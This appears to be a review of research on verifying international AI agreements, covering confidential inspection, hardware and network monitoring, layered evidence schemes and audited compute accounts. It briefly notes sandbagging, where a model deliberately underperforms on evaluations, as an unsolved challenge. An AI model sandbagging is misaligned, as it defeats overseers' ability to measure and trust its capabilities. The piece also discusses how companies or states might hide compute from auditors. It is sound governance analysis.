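Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that new instruments that let states learn more from a distance do not always make agreements easier, because the same information can serve both verification and espionage. Daley applies this argument to AI. He places large AI clusters between missile silos, which are easy to recognise and sit apart from civilian life, and fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The clusters are conspicuous industrial sites, but one cluster may serve customers, researchers and an intelligence agency at the same time.

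In Daley's account, each improvement in analysis can leave the two sides with fewer agreements that both would accept. A long series of compliance reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures may reveal how reliable a country's computing is. The inspected state also has to worry about what future AI systems could extract from current records. It therefore allows less access, which leaves the tester with more doubt. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand a stricter standard, which requires still more access.

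Daley wants designs that separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what the tester collected, kept and passed on. He calls this property filterability and considers it unproven against a hostile state. He also proposes joint tests of how much each verification system detects and how much information it leaks, before governments commit to fixed positions. Scientists did similar work for two decades on methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban's monitoring system, but AI developers will not wait that long.

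### The case for confidential verification

Harack proposes using software as the inspector, because both sides can examine a program in advance and confirm that it will release only the agreed result, whereas a human inspector would remember other things they saw. The non-profit OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic have demonstrated this approach in an exchange where each party had data it did not want to reveal to the others. Harack thinks the approach could already work at scale for commercial models.

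He is less confident about state secrets, because the industry did not design its sealed hardware to withstand attacks by a great power. For these he suggests a neutral data centre that both sides help to secure. Hashes recorded on the inspected party's own machines would prove that it had brought the same data to the neutral site. The tester would run its secret questions there, and neither side would see the other's material.

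Some engineers want to avoid relying on the AI chips at all. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic on the link between a data centre and the outside world. The records are evidence of what the computers did, but someone still has to work out whether that complied with the rules. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes equipment that is fitted to existing AI hardware and could in principle be built from off-the-shelf parts. Confidential data would never leave the building, even in encrypted form. Guards and inspectors would have to check that the devices were installed and wired correctly, but would not have to examine the inside of every chip.

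These designs can greatly reduce what an inspection gives away, but even a pass or fail reveals some information. A tester who could keep choosing new pass marks could find a score between 0 and 100 to within one point in seven tests, because each result halves the remaining range. The parties would therefore have to fix the pass mark and the number of tests in advance. As Daley notes, safeguards on the agreed inspections cannot restrict what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

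Secret questions also create a trust problem, because the inspected party has to accept a failing result on a test it has never seen. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call for "meta-evaluations", methods for showing that a private test measures what its owner claims and serves no hidden purpose, though they concede that these may never be perfect.

The choice of tester can also reduce the risk of exposing secrets. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that Australia would be a good candidate because it has no frontier laboratory that could profit from a rival's secrets. But it admits that Beijing is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral.

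### Proposals for a complete system

An Oxford report by Harack and colleagues is among the more optimistic. They assume that developers can train large models across many small sites, that algorithms will improve quickly, and that the agreement will cover secret military uses. Even so, they expect that states could verify rules for AI in data centres, which they rate as unverifiable today, after five years of serious effort by governments. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect the same effort to improve verifiability only from "very limited" to "limited". New monitoring devices placed outside the AI chips might take as little as several months to develop and deploy, though the researchers say the cost and difficulty of doing this at scale are still unknown.

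Capability tests have a secondary role in the plan by Harack and colleagues. The hardware first establishes which model and data the inspected party used, and the tester's questions then run on that exact model. They advise states to develop their own tests and keep parts of them secret. They also list sandbagging among the open-ended challenges of evaluating models, so the neutral data centre would confirm which model is being tested but not whether it is deliberately underperforming.

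Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence for activities that use thousands of AI chips for months:

1. security features inside the chips
2. taps on the network between the chips
3. sensors that measure power and other physical signals
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence

Each layer of the proposed scheme is meant to be able to verify compliance by itself. Checking test results is one part of confirming that declared work follows the rules, and separate checks have to establish that there is no undeclared work. According to the proposal, verifying that a score is below some limit also does not prove that the limit makes anyone safer.

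If all six layers were independent and each performed like the test in the earlier example, six clean results would reduce a 10% suspicion to about 0.06%. But the layers could share weaknesses. A small, loyal team that never talks could defeat whistleblower programmes and interviews, and make human spies' work much harder. The network taps and physical sensors both depend on trusted computers to analyse their data. If the six layers provided only as much evidence as three independent ones, the suspicion would fall to about 0.8%. That would still be much better than a single test, but the technical layers don't yet work well enough to achieve it. Baker and colleagues think the personnel layers could offer some assurance with little preparation.

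MIRI puts less trust in capability tests. It has long argued that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, so it has reason to tolerate very few missed violations. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work sets out three goals: tracking chips, verifying that they are not doing large-scale training, and certifying evaluations. On the third, it says that even if the problems of security and model identity were solved, capabilities would still be outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Evaluations might catch up if an agreement slowed AI progress. MIRI's position therefore implies that controls on computing come first and make useful capability tests possible later.

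These groups overlap. Aaron Scher of MIRI co-wrote the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage co-wrote both that report and the six-layer proposal. The groups therefore did not reach their shared preference for monitoring hardware entirely independently.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has authors from both China and the West, describes three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It starts by turning a policy goal into a concrete claim that someone can check. On that approach, a capability test is useful when the claim is about what a system can do, but claims about where a model runs or how its developer trained it need other evidence. According to the paper, the mechanisms vary in maturity, and finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take further research and work with public authorities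 and industry.

An agreement made now would be blunter because there are no working tools to verify it. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, thinks a pause in training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The data centres could be turned back on once verification improved.

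### Audited compute accounts

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies account for their computing much as they account for money. Each company would log the user, chips and duration of every job, and classify the job by whether it helps improve AI capabilities. The company would publish the totals about every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. In their illustration, a company that is not slowing down uses about 66% of its computing to improve capabilities. A company that is slowing down uses 20% for that purpose and 51% to serve customers.

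In a blog post of the same title, they estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development, by about a year. They call this a rough estimate and say they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

Capability tests have almost no role in these accounts, except as another use of computing for the company to record. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly any restriction on AI research needs such accounts, including a rule that delays the internal use of new models. Otherwise a company could follow the rule on the computers the auditor sees and break it on the rest.

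Dean and Larsen say their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. With additional measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure. If that means 6% of all the company's computing, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities could be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows. That error is small compared with a fall from 66% to 20%, so auditors could use the accounts to show that a company had slowed down a great deal, but they would have much more trouble proving that it had kept to exactly 15%. The 6% figure is also a forecast for a system that no company has built yet.

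Classification is one of the two weak points that worry Dean and Larsen most, because a company can mislabel research without telling an outright lie. For example, work on making a model more reliable may also make it more capable. As a check, they would have the company publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as unrelated to capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to their use of computing. If a tenth of that computing was going to capabilities research, the sample would include at least one such project 96% of the time. If the share was only 2%, the chance would be 45%. The auditor would still have to recognise from the description that the project was capabilities research.

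The other weak point is computing missing from the company's accounts. This is a more serious problem when a foreign government has to rely on those accounts, because a company that hides a cluster from its auditor risks legal penalties at home, while a state can hide one and tell the auditor not to look for it. Better logs would not solve that problem, and *How to Catch a GPU* leaves open how the United States and China would verify each other's domestic enforcement.
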